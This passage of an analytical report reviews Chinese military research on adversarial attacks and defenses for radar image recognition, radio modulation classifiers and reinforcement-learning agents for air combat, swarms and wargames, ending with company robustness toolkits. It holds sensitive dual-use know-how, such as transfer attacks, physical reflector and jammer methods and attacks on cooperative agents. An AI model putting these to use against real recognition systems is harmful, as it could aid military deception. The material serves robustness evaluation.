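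A high-resolution range profile is a one-dimensional graph of the energy returned from each thin slice of distance, called a range cell. An aircraft appears as a row of peaks. According to *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a radar can obtain a profile faster than a SAR image because it collects echoes for less time, and this speed suits quick decisions. The drawback is that the peaks move when the aircraft turns.

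Modulation recognition identifies the scheme by which a radio transmitter varies a wave's amplitude, phase or frequency to encode data. QPSK, for example, uses four phases. The classifier predicts the scheme from a short series of signal samples. An eavesdropper needs to know the scheme before demodulating and decrypting the message.

### NUDT's ship test and two-sensor attack

In their 2021 review, Sun and colleagues also tested a ResNet-101 network on ships. They chose 420 good-quality SAR images of container ships, cargo ships, fishing boats and tankers, and kept about a fifth for testing. Structural similarity in the table is 1 when the altered image is identical to the original:

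| Attack | Ships labeled correctly | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 62.8% | 0.08 |
| PGD (many steps) | 29.1% | 0.23 |
| DeepFool (smallest change) | 29.1% | 0.90 |
| C&W (smallest change) | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| HSJA (queries only) | 62.8% | 0.68 |
| One pixel | 79.8% | 0.90 |

The table doesn't include accuracy on unaltered images, but it was presumably at least 79.8%, since an attack should not improve it. DeepFool reduced accuracy as much as PGD did, with a far less visible change to the images. Images altered by FGSM bore almost no resemblance to the originals, probably because much of a ship image is dark sea, where any added pattern stands out.

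The infrared experiments left open whether adding radar would help a camera-based system. Sun and colleagues tested this with paired optical and SAR images of five kinds of land cover, such as forest and water. They changed one pixel at the same position in both images, but by different amounts. The optical network's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 31.0% and the SAR network's from 81.2% to 42.1%. The two networks worked separately, so the experiment did not test a fused system. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, and no obvious object would change just one pixel for both sensors. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a second sensor will catch the first one's mistakes.

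### A transfer attack from the Information Engineering University

*Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a transfer attack, which the researchers developed because they would not have access to an enemy's network in military use. They worked at the Information Engineering University, which belonged to the PLA's Strategic Support Force.

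The attack extends a many-step attack by Dong of Tsinghua, which carries momentum from one step to the next, in three ways. At random steps, the program filters the speckle out of the image and multiplies in fresh speckle, so that the attack can't rely on the random grain of one image. It uses an optimizer that looks one step ahead before choosing a direction. It also attacks several substitute networks at once and combines their outputs.

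To test it, Wan and colleagues built each attack on all their networks except one and used it against the one they had left out. They had ten networks for MSTAR and five for ships. Success means that an image the network had labeled correctly is now labeled wrongly:

| Network attacked | Images | Weakest rival attack | Best rival attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Vehicles | 46.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
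| A-ConvNet | Vehicles | 33.0% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| MobileViTv2 | Vehicles | 24.0% | 56.0% | 78.0% |
| VGG-16 | Ships | 22.5% | 56.0% | 62.0% |
| AlexNet | Ships | 12.5% | 36.0% | 70.0% |

The abstract reports an improvement of 3 to 55 percentage points for MSTAR vehicles and 6 to 57.5 for ships. Each range runs from the smallest lead over the best of six rival methods to the largest lead over the weakest, Fast C&W, which is designed to produce adversarial examples quickly rather than to make them transfer well. Averaged over all the networks, the lead over the best rival is still clear, at about 14 points for vehicles and 16 for ships.

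The ship results come from very few images. Wan and colleagues list 86 test images, and their class sizes match those of the 420-image NUDT set exactly. Their networks labeled only 68% to 73% of the unaltered ships correctly. Nearly all the new attack's success rates on ships are even whole percentages, as they would be in a test on 50 images, where the six-point lead on VGG-16 would amount to three ships.

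With a single substitute network, the attack success rate on vehicles ranged from 12.5% to 78.5%, depending on which substitute and target were paired. An army that guesses wrongly about the enemy's network could do much worse than the table shows. The substitutes and targets were also trained on the same images, a large advantage that a real attacker would not have.

*Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR*, an NUDT study by Su, Quan and colleagues submitted in September 2025, removed this advantage by dividing MSTAR into 2,782 images for the attacker and 2,776 for the target's side. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9.0% on average, but its average lead over other methods was only 2.25%. They then looked for the largest change that a YOLOv10 detector would not detect. At that size, the target network still labeled 28.8% of the images correctly. Su and colleagues report that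 the attack remained effective against six defenses, with accuracy between 19.9% and 28.8%. The defenses are named after attack algorithms, so they probably involved training on examples from those attacks.

### Changing an image and changing an echo

Like the digital camera tests, all of these attacks edit the finished image, although an opponent in the field could change only the target, its surroundings or the signals that reach the radar. A painted pattern looks roughly like its digital design when a camera photographs it, but *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* points out that this isn't true of SAR, because the image depends on imaging equations.

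A simplified version of the model that Gao and colleagues describe shows why. For a radar frequency $f$ and viewing angle $\varphi$, the echo from a vehicle is roughly

$$E(f,\varphi)=\sum_k A_k\,\exp\!\Big(-j\,\frac{4\pi f}{c}\,(x_k\cos\varphi+y_k\sin\varphi)\Big),$$

where each $k$ is a strongly reflecting part, such as a corner, with strength $A_k$ and position $(x_k, y_k)$. The speed of light is $c$, and $j$ is the imaginary unit. The radar measures this sum at many frequencies and angles and computes the image from it. Someone who puts a metal reflector on the vehicle adds one term to the sum. In the image, that term becomes a bright spot whose shape depends on the radar, so the attacker can't set the neighboring pixels one by one. The reflector also has to keep its effect over all the angles from which the radar collects echoes.

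*A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by where they enter the imaging process. Digital attacks alter the finished image. "Pseudo-physical" attacks do too, but only in ways that resemble real reflections. Physical attacks alter the target's response or the returning echo. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the survey, makes the same criticism of earlier work and proposes a method that follows the actual imaging process.

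*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known pseudo-physical attack, which adds a few artificial scatterers to the image, with shapes taken from the full version of the echo model. On MSTAR, these changes survived the transformations of SAR processing better than unrestricted pixel changes did. Gao and colleagues consider this approach more promising for physical use, but note that it works on a single still image and doesn't model how the change would behave as the target moves.

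Restricting where an attacker can make changes weakens the attack, according to a fairly direct measurement in the survey by Ruan and colleagues. Under a one-pixel attack, five networks mislabeled an average of 16.8% of images. This fell to 8.8% when the attack was restricted using Otsu thresholding, a common way to separate a target from its background. The networks mislabeled 2.6% of images without any attack, so the restriction removed more than half of the attack's effect.

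Other results from different stages of the process are harder to compare, because the networks and the limits differ:

| What the attacker changes | Study | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel, using nine substitute networks | Wan and colleagues | 62% to 92% |
| A few reflecting points on the target | *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* | 35.8% on average |
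| Corner reflectors added to the target | Ruan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Corner reflectors with adjusted surface roughness | Ruan and colleagues | 85.6% |

The amplitude-modulation study kept the strength of each point within the radar's dynamic range and checked the result with simulated echoes. Its average covers ten networks.

The two reflector results show that an attack based on a physical model can still have a high success rate. Adding metal corners had little effect, and changing their reflection coefficient raised success only to 15.6%. Changing the scattering coefficient raised it to 72.2%, and roughness worked best. The difficulty is then in making surfaces with the calculated properties and keeping mud and rain from changing them. The test was also small, with percentages that fit a set of 90 images. The average scores for "T-72" and "BMP-2" add up to almost exactly 1, so the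 network apparently chose between only those two vehicles.

The type of network also affects how often attacks succeed. In the same survey, an attack called SAR-SPA succeeded on 60% to 83% of images against eight convolutional networks, but on only 15% and 31% against two transformers, a newer design. Transformers can still be vulnerable, since the highest figure in Wan and colleagues' vehicle test, 92%, was against one.

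Newer work concentrates on physically realizable attacks. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *An active jammer-based adversarial attack method against SAR automatic target recognition*, use a transmitter instead of passive reflectors. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* attacks detectors instead of classifiers and limits the patch's energy. It describes earlier attacks as largely digital.

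### Range profiles, jammers and a missile institute

Range profiles are simpler to attack physically, because a jammer can add a false peak by sending back a pulse at the right moment. Gao and colleagues found only four published attacks on them. Three change every range cell. In one of these, small changes made the network label an An-26 transport plane as a Yak-42 airliner. The fourth changes only the few cells where a change does the most harm, on the assumption that a deception jammer would add signal there. It caused an An-26 to be labeled as a Cessna.

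Timing would have to be precise, because neighboring cells in a radar with cells 0.3 meters deep are only two nanoseconds apart, and a pulse that arrives slightly late lands in the wrong cell. Gao and colleagues think the jammer method is promising for physical use but note that it ignores changes in the aircraft's attitude. The data also covered only three aircraft types, so the two mistakes are weak evidence about a system that has to recognize dozens.

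In 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no defense designed for range profiles. Shen, Chen and Zhong have since proposed one in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* (2026). Their defense has three layers: adversarial training, a network that removes noise from the input, and a final check for anomalies. Their study used 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target. Shen and Chen work at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, a missile-systems institute, and Zhong works at a national laboratory for automatic target recognition in Changsha.

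With all three layers of defense, the attack success rate was 9.2%. Accuracy on unaltered profiles fell by 2.1 percentage points, and recognition time rose by less than 20%. Both effects would matter in a missile with little computing power and little time. The abstract gives no success rate for the undefended network, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It lists FGSM, PGD and a transfer attack but no adaptive attack.

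### Detecting altered SAR images

In *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2024) of the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, another of the Seven Sons, tried to catch altered images before the classifier could act on them. They first measured the effect of attacks of different sizes, which depended heavily on both the perturbation budget and the dataset. Against a ResNet-18 trained on MSTAR, FGSM's success rate was 2% at a budget of 0.005 and 78% at 0.030. On a set of satellite scenes, it was already 84% at 0.005.

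The detector first converts the image into its spatial frequencies and measures how unevenly the energy is spread. It flags the image as altered if this measure crosses a threshold. It passes the remaining images to two networks, only one of them adversarially trained, and flags any image that the two label differently. At a perturbation budget of about 0.02, it distinguished altered from unaltered images with 95.7% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 71% to 88% for three older detectors.

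Half of the images in this test were altered, far more than a radar system would normally process. If one image in 1,000 were altered and the detector were wrong about 4% of the ordinary ones, it would raise about 40 false alarms for each real attack. In the class-by-class test, the count for each vehicle equals the training and test images combined, so the test seems to include images that the networks had trained on. Even so, the detector missed a fifth of the altered bulldozer images in that test. As in the missile institute's study, the attacks were not adapted to the defense.

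### Radio signals over the air

*Research Progress of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Signal Modulation Recognition* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviews attacks on modulation classifiers. Hu is at the 29th Research Institute of the China Electronics Technology Group, a state defense electronics company, and the other authors are at the Army Engineering University. They call an attack physical if a transmitter sends it through the air to the receiver, and a data attack if the altered signal goes straight into the classifier. They write that most research assumes data attacks.

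For a physical attack, the receiver gets

$$y = h_s x + h_a \delta + n,$$

where $x$ is the original signal, $\delta$ the attacker's addition and $n$ noise. The factors $h_s$ and $h_a$ describe what happens to each signal on its way, including loss of strength and a shift in phase. (Jiang and colleagues define the second factor slightly differently, but an attack from a separate transmitter needs this version.)

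The phase shift alone can ruin an attack. Suppose the attacker has chosen $\delta$ to push the classifier toward a wrong answer as strongly as possible. If $\delta$ is small and arrives with a phase error of $\theta$ relative to the signal, its effect is proportional to $\cos\theta$. A phase error of 60 degrees halves the effect, and one of 90 degrees removes it. At 180 degrees, the attack pushes the classifier toward the right answer.

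Jiang and colleagues list fading, noise, delay and frequency shift as factors that weaken attacks. They cite an experiment by Flowers and colleagues in which modulation classifiers remained vulnerable over the air, but the attack lost much of its effect. An attack that fools one receiver may also fail on another a short distance away because the signal takes a different path. Researchers usually address this by including the channel when they compute the attack and searching for a perturbation $\delta$ that works under many likely conditions, much as camouflage designers vary the light and the angle.

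A jammer also has to detect a transmission before it can interfere with it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) tested this on a related task, recognizing individual transmitters by small hardware flaws. The simulated attacker detected a packet, synchronized with it, switched to transmitting, and started after a further delay of up to one millisecond. This worked less well than covering the whole packet but better than transmitting continuously without synchronizing. A modulation classifier may leave even less time. For example, one that uses 128 samples at a million samples per second has all its data after 0.13 milliseconds.

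These problems are much smaller when the sender wants to protect its own message. The transmitter adds $\delta$ to its own signal, so both take the same path and arrive with the intended timing and relative phase. An eavesdropper's classifier then misidentifies the modulation scheme, which the intended receiver already knows. The sender still has to guess which classifier the eavesdropper uses, and a strong $\delta$ also causes errors at the intended receiver. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) simulates this use with a ResNet-18 as the eavesdropper's classifier and five models of the radio channel, three of which include fading. For an army, hiding its own signals this way looks more practical than disrupting an enemy's classifier from a separate transmitter.

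Researchers have no agreed way to score these experiments. Jiang and colleagues argue that the error rate is not enough and that testers should also report the perturbation's power relative to the signal and the changes in amplitude and phase. Many of the studies they list used one of a few public datasets or signals the researchers generated themselves. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as well validated and widely used, while newer defenses try to clean or reconstruct the signal before classifying it. Jiang and colleagues warn that an enemy may use an attack that was not in the training data.

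## Robustness tests of learning agents for air combat and command

Chinese groups have trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, to fly dogfights, steer robot swarms and move units in computer wargames. An enemy can mislead an agent through its sensors, as in the camera and radar experiments, or act in ways the agent handles badly. Almost all the tests take place in simulators.

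### From wrong labels to lost engagements

An agent's error changes the situations it faces next, unlike a classifier's error on a test image. A fighter that turns the wrong way may have its opponent behind it a few seconds later, and may then lose even if every later decision is perfect.

If an attack causes a wrong action in 1% of an agent's decisions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong action in a fight with 200 decisions is about 87%. Many of these errors do no harm because the agent corrects them a moment later, but an error at a critical moment can make the agent lose the fight. The share of wrong decisions is a poor guide to the damage, so testers measure the outcome of the fight instead.

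The usual measure is the expected return. The agent receives a reward $r_t$ after each step $t$, and the tester adds up the rewards in each run and averages the totals over many runs:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the return under an attack $\nu$, and $B$ is the set of all attacks within the budget, the drop in expected return is

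$$\Delta J = J(\pi)-\min_{\nu\in B}J(\pi,\nu).$$

No tester can try every attack, so apart from sampling error, a measured drop is a lower limit on the true one.

In air combat, the reward is often 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Without discounting, the expected return is then the share of wins minus the share of losses. Here are two invented agents:

| Agent | Wins | Losses | Ties | Return |
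|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no attack | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.65 |
| A, under attack | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.05 |
| B, no attack | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.60 |
| B, under attack | 50% | 15% | 35% | 0.35 |

Both agents win half their fights under attack, but A loses three times as many aircraft as B. A's return drops by 0.60 and B's by 0.25. Win rates alone would not show most of this difference.

Win rates also depend heavily on the opponent. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tested the best of ten trained agents against eight opponent strategies it had not seen before. The agent's win rate ranged from 53.00% to 85.75%. These percentages are consistent with 400 fights per opponent, which would give a margin of error of at most five points, so the differences are mostly not due to chance. An opponent trained specifically to beat this agent might do better than any of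 the eight.

### Four kinds of test

Testers can interfere with an agent at four points:

- **False observations.** The tester changes what the agent perceives and leaves the world as it is. The agent might see the enemy aircraft 100 meters from its true position, for example.
- **Altered actions or communications.** The tester replaces some of the agent's chosen actions, or changes the messages that it receives from teammates. This can represent damaged controls, a hijacked drone or a compromised data link.
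- **Changed dynamics.** The tester changes how the world responds, for instance by making the aircraft heavier or slower than it was in training.
- **Adversarial policy.** The tester trains another participant, usually the opponent, to behave in ways that make the agent fail. The agent's sensors, controls and physics all work normally.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks by a trained adversary in two-player games between simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling. The adversary learned by playing against a victim whose policy stayed fixed. In two of the four games, the trained adversaries beat most victims more often than the ordinary opponents did. They were competitive in a third game and did poorly in the fourth, in which the bodies were simpler.

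An adversarial policy is a realistic threat in air combat because the enemy can attack an agent just by flying differently, without breaking into any system. There is also no obvious perturbation budget, since the enemy can use any maneuver its aircraft can perform. The attacker's main limit is access, because learning to exploit an agent usually takes a very large number of practice fights against it. An air force without a captured copy would have to practice on a substitute, and the weakness it found might not transfer to the real agent.

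### Chinese air-combat agents

The clearest Chinese example of a false-observation test is in *UAV Autonomous Aerial Combat Maneuver Strategy Generation with Observation Error* (2020), from Northwestern Polytechnical University. Kong, Zhou and colleagues object that earlier air-combat agents received perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. In their simulation, a drone fights one opponent at close range with guns. The agent receives 14 numbers for the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and controls its drone's acceleration along the flight path, turning force and roll angle.

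In their model, an adversary replaces the true situation $s$ with a false one $\nu(s)$ close to it. The agent chooses the action $\pi(\nu(s))$, but the aircraft continue from the true situation. During training, the group adds a penalty based on an upper bound on how much such an error could reduce performance. This favors policies that change the maneuver little when the reading is slightly wrong.

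Kong and colleagues represent sensor errors as random disturbances within a fixed range, set for each of the 14 numbers from its standard deviation. The term "adversary" is therefore too strong, because the test covers an imperfect radar but not one that an enemy is deliberately deceiving. The abstract reports that simulations confirmed the agent's robustness but gives no win rates.

The simulator's definition of a win also makes the test easier. An aircraft wins if it keeps its nose within 30 degrees of the opponent, from a position roughly behind it, for five decision periods in a row. At one kilometer, an error of 100 meters to the side changes the target's bearing by about six degrees, which would make a real gun miss but would often still count toward a win in the simulator.

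The group also used a robust multi-agent method in *Air combat autonomous maneuver decision for one-on-one within visual range engagement* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). An agent that learns alone may never settle on a policy if its surroundings, including the opponent, keep changing. Multi-agent training is meant to solve this problem, which has more to do with stable learning than with resistance to attack.

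A Beihang study, *Autonomous UAV Maneuvering Decisions* (2024), comes closer to using an adversarial policy. Its algorithm searches for the enemy's best strategy and raises the enemy's win rate against "our UAV". The researchers then use that strategy to improve their own drone's decisions, which they argue is more reliable than assuming how the enemy will fight. Searching first for a strategy that beats the agent is the right order for a robustness test.

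*知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计* (roughly, "designing air-combat strategies for multiple opponents with knowledge and data"), by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), describes a learning agent for fights between teams of aircraft in a national air-combat contest. Most of the authors are at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They wrote a rule-based strategy with adjustable styles, used it to generate training data, and then trained the agent against a changing selection of opponents. The agent won over 70% of its fights against 12 of the contest's top 16 teams.

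Those teams had varied styles and strong programs, so they tested the agent harder than a single scripted opponent would have. But they had built their programs to win a contest, and nothing suggests that they had studied this agent. The result shows that the agent copes with variety, though it may still have a weakness that none of the 12 exploited.

An American contest illustrates such a weakness. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which finished second. In the final, it seemed to break off its attacks inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while the winning agent kept coming head-on. Its developers had also given it no information about the opponent's remaining health and no reward for reducing it, so the agent learned to give up near-victories. A search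 for an adversarial policy would probably find habits like these quickly.

If an electronic warfare agent chooses how to jam from the signals it receives, its enemy can alter the agent's observations just by transmitting differently, without any access to the jammer's software. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, developed a black-box attack on a jamming agent, with the attacker as the side trying to avoid being jammed.

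A limited search found no win rates for a Chinese air-combat agent both before and after an adversarial attack. The search did not include NUDT, the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics or the Air Force Engineering University by name, and it covered only the abstracts of several studies, so such figures may well exist.

### Beihang's attack from inside a team

Drones that work as a team have an additional weakness, because each one reacts to what the others do. Beihang researchers exploited this in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Their attacker controls one member of the team and uses its behavior to mislead the rest. It can't change what the others see, choose which member it controls, or inspect their neural networks.

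Li, Guo and colleagues found that simply maximizing mutual information is a poor way to find an influential behavior. Mutual information measures how much the attacker's action reveals about a teammate's next action. Because the teammates' policies are fixed, the attacker can raise this score most easily by adapting its own actions to theirs, which does no harm. The researchers therefore removed the part of the measure that rewards such adaptation.

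The attack then has three parts. One network learns to predict how each teammate will respond to the attacker's actions. A second reinforcement-learning agent works out which action by each teammate would hurt the team most in the long run. The attacker itself learns from the reward

$$r_t = r_t^{\alpha} + \lambda I_t,$$

where $r_t^{\alpha}$ is the reward for harming the team, $I_t$ measures how close the teammates' predicted actions are to the harmful ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The helper agent sees the entire simulated world, but only during training. Afterward, the attacker has only its own observations.

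The group tested the attack on six combat tasks in the computer game StarCraft II and six tasks in which several agents jointly move a simulated body. It outperformed four rival attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a StarCraft battle of 10 units against 11, the attacker split its own side into two groups, which reached the enemy at different times and spread their fire over many targets instead of destroying one enemy at a time. These are recognizable military failures, and they occurred while each unit was still following the policy it had learned for winning.

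The group reported its results as the attacker's reward, which for StarCraft combines the team's losses with the enemy's, so they can't be converted into win rates. It compared its method with other attacks but not with a captured unit that stands still. Losing one unit in ten weakens a team by itself, so without that control it is unclear how much of the damage came from misleading the other units.

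Li, Guo and colleagues also ran the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. They trained the attacker in simulation and tested each method ten times on the physical robots. Their attack outscored the best rival by 5.43 on average, a statistically significant difference. In photographs of the final positions, one robot had joined the attacker instead of the main group, which did not happen under any of the rival attacks. This effect is modest for an attack meant to produce the worst possible cooperation.

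The attack is black-box, but it needs a simulator in which the victim agents respond as they would in the field, so an enemy would have to capture the agents' software or imitate it well.

### 82,620 tests of cooperative agents

Two years later, a Beihang group that included some of the same researchers published a much larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It covers 18 tasks in which agents control robot hands, small quadrotor drones, traffic signals or the voltage in a power grid. None of the tasks involves combat, although the quadrotor tasks are relevant to military swarms.

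The researchers trained 34 versions of the agents for each task, changing one training setting at a time, and repeated each training run with five random seeds, which produced 3,060 trained teams across all tasks. They scored every team 27 times, once without interference and twice for each of 13 disturbances, for a total of 82,620 evaluations.

Six of the disturbances falsify observations and six alter actions. Each set includes random, short-sighted worst-case and learned attacks, either on the whole team with a small budget or on one member with twice that budget. The last disturbance changes physical properties such as mass and speed, and the score is the worst of 50 runs.

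Li, Mao and colleagues score agents on both robustness and resilience for each disturbance. Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance continues. To measure resilience, they remove the disturbance and see how much reward the agents collect from the situation it caused. A drone, for example, would be robust if it fought on while a sensor was jammed, and resilient if it recovered after the jamming stopped. The researchers found that agents could have either property without the other.

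Performance without interference predicted robustness well when disturbances were mild, but less well as they grew more severe. If a developer reports only that a swarm performs well in normal conditions and tolerates a little sensor noise, readers therefore learn little about how it would perform under a serious attack.

The most important finding for qualification is that robustness to one kind of disturbance didn't reliably carry over to others. The MADDPG algorithm, which adds random noise to its actions throughout training, coped better with altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with false observations. Testing against only one kind of disturbance could therefore favor the wrong algorithm.

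Li, Mao and colleagues also conclude that robustness doesn't carry over between attacks on one agent and attacks on the whole team. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the published significance test comparing kinds of disturbance implies 156 correlations, so the group probably counted each pair twice. The test comparing attacks on one agent with attacks on the team seems to have the same problem. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics, leaving only the difference between kinds of disturbance significant at the usual 5% level. The conclusion about one agent and the team does have some separate support, because agents that an earlier method trained to handle small disturbances to every agent failed when a large disturbance hit just one.

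Training settings influenced the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. The best settings for each task improved robustness by an average of 34.78%. This figure is probably too high, because the group chose the settings using the same kinds of scores that it then reported. But when it applied the settings to a separate method designed for robustness, that method improved by 65.83%, so the way the group chose the settings does not fully explain the benefit.

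### What testers ask of wargame agents

A command agent moves whole units instead of steering one aircraft. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reviews how Chinese researchers build and evaluate such agents. Yin, Zhao and colleagues work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs an open platform where programs play wargames against each other and against people. The review also names agents from military institutions, including the Information Engineering University and an officers' college of the People's Armed Police.

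Agents are harder to test in wargames than in StarCraft. The two sides are deliberately unequal, so one may have more tanks and the other better reconnaissance. Lost units never return, and dice influence every exchange of fire, so the same attack may destroy a squad or do nothing. Because of this randomness, a reliable win rate requires many games. If an agent's true win rate is 50%, ten games against a human expert give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

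Evaluators mostly rank agents by their win rates against other agents, often with the Elo system from chess. Elo gives each player a rating $R$ and predicts that A will beat B with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Elo ratings assume that strength lies on a single scale. In wargames, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. If each strategy wins 80% of its games against the one it beats, and all three play each other equally often, they end up with the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every pairing. An enemy could use C against a highly rated A, whose weakness to C would not show in the ratings. Yin and colleagues describe a multidimensional version of Elo that handles such cycles better, but consider current methods still quite limited for wargames.

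Human experts also grade agents on their use of weapons and terrain, coordination, cleverness and speed of reaction. In 2020, the agent AlphaWar passed a Turing test in games against professional players. But neither humanlike play nor a high grade for use of terrain is evidence of robustness.

Yin and colleagues list surprises that could upset an agent's plan, such as a destroyed bridge, bad weather, low morale or reinforcements that were not in the scenario. They note that researchers had done little work on these effects. The journal accepted the review in September 2021, so newer studies may have examined some of them. In the terms used above, most of these surprises are changes in dynamics, and none is a deliberate attempt to deceive the agent.

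*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) tests agents against deliberate deception. The researchers altered the observations of agents commanding a blue force on two simulated battlefields. One agent finished far fewer games with the blue force healthier than the red. Another agent, trained with a different algorithm, performed almost as well even when its observations were changed greatly. After comparing it with a partly trained agent, the researchers suspected that the attack does more damage to better-trained agents. A small drop in performance can therefore indicate either robustness or poor training, since a poorly trained agent already performs badly without an attack.

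### Why retraining moves the weakness

The natural response to a successful attack is to train the agent against it. This usually helps against that attack but can create a new weakness. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the games and loses 25%. After the developer retrains the agent against this opponent, it plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. The paper player now loses more often than it wins, but an opponent who always plays rock wins 50% and loses 25%, so the new weakness is as large as the old one.

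In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can gain an advantage over a player who chooses each option with equal probability. Two-sided wargames also have such strategies in principle, called Nash equilibria, but Yin and colleagues explain that the established methods for computing them can handle only games far simpler than a wargame. Self-play, in which an agent trains against versions of itself, succeeded in StarCraft but is not guaranteed to get close to an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy is also cautious and may not suit the weaker side.

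In *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), each new generation of an agent trains against a random mix of earlier strategies. The researchers note that a later generation may do worse against a particular opponent because it learns to do well on average. An enemy who knew which opponent that was would always use the same strategy as that opponent.

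Retraining can also leave an agent open to a different kind of attack. Li, Mao and colleagues cite an earlier method whose agents learned to withstand altered actions but remained vulnerable to false observations. Even so, Feng and colleagues' 70% win rate against a dozen strong teams suggests that training against many opponents removes the easiest openings, so an enemy has to work harder to find another. To measure how much harder, a tester would have to train a new attacker against the retrained agent and compare how much training it needed with how much the original attacker needed.

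### From the simulator to aircraft and staffs

The Beihang robot tests are the best evidence here that a result from simulation can hold on physical machines, since the same attack was the most effective in both settings. But small robots on an indoor floor move slowly and can stop at any time, whereas a fighter must keep flying at speeds where a short delay or a small error in its flight model soon puts it away from its expected position. The 2025 Beihang study calls its test environments "real-world" because they use real data or model existing robots, but the tests ran on computers.

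Simulation can also overstate or understate an agent's weaknesses. A trained opponent may win by exploiting an error in the simulated physics, a weakness that a real aircraft would not have. Kong and colleagues' model treats each aircraft as a moving point and has no missiles, decoys or terrain, so an agent that is robust in it has not been tested against most of what could deceive it in real combat. A weakness found in simulation is a good reason for further tests, preferably in a second simulator built by someone else, but a high win rate under attack is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is safe to use.

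Command agents are tested in conditions even further from real use. A wargame may hide enemy units from an agent, but it normally reports the visible ones correctly, whereas a real headquarters receives reports that are late, contradictory or false. Even the wargame about deception in Chen's *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022) assumes that a sensor has been deceived and doesn't test whether the deception would work.

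A command agent would probably advise officers instead of giving orders. They might reject a strange plan caused by an attack, or accept it because the agent had usually been right. The Academy of Sciences platform supports games in which people and programs play on the same side, so researchers could measure this by feeding false reports to the program and counting how often its human partners notice.

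## Company toolkits and what they measure

Most of the researchers who ran the experiments above wrote their own tests, but a developer without a research team can use a ready-made toolkit. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu have released free software for attacking image classifiers, and RealAI sells a testing platform. The newer products mostly test chatbots and language-model agents (programs that use other software to carry out tasks).

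### Two things called RealSafe

RealSafe was originally the name of a Tsinghua University software library that the group now calls ARES. Dong and colleagues introduced it in slides on their benchmark as a new platform for research on adversarial machine learning. RealAI, where one of the benchmark's authors worked, uses the same name for a commercial product. The company was founded in July 2018 with the support of Tsinghua's AI institute, according to 投中网's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a short report on a Chinese investment news site. The product therefore probably grew out of the research, though how much code it shares with the library is unknown.

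The commercial RealSafe is much harder to assess than the library. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes it as software that automatically builds test cases to fool a model and checks how well the model withstands them. *RealAI Reviews*, on the software review site G2, lists it as a security platform alongside RealRange, a testing ground, and RealGuard, a firewall for face recognition. Neither description specifies which models RealSafe accepts, which attacks it runs or what its report contains.

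RealAI is still active. It raised several hundred million yuan in two funding rounds announced in July 2026, mainly to develop and sell secure large-model systems. The funding is little indication of whether it still updates its tests for image recognizers.

### EasyRobust and its scores

Alibaba's toolkit is far better documented. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library for training and testing image classifiers. The library is written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. Four of the paper's six authors are at Alibaba, and another, Hang Su of Tsinghua, also worked on the Tsinghua benchmark.

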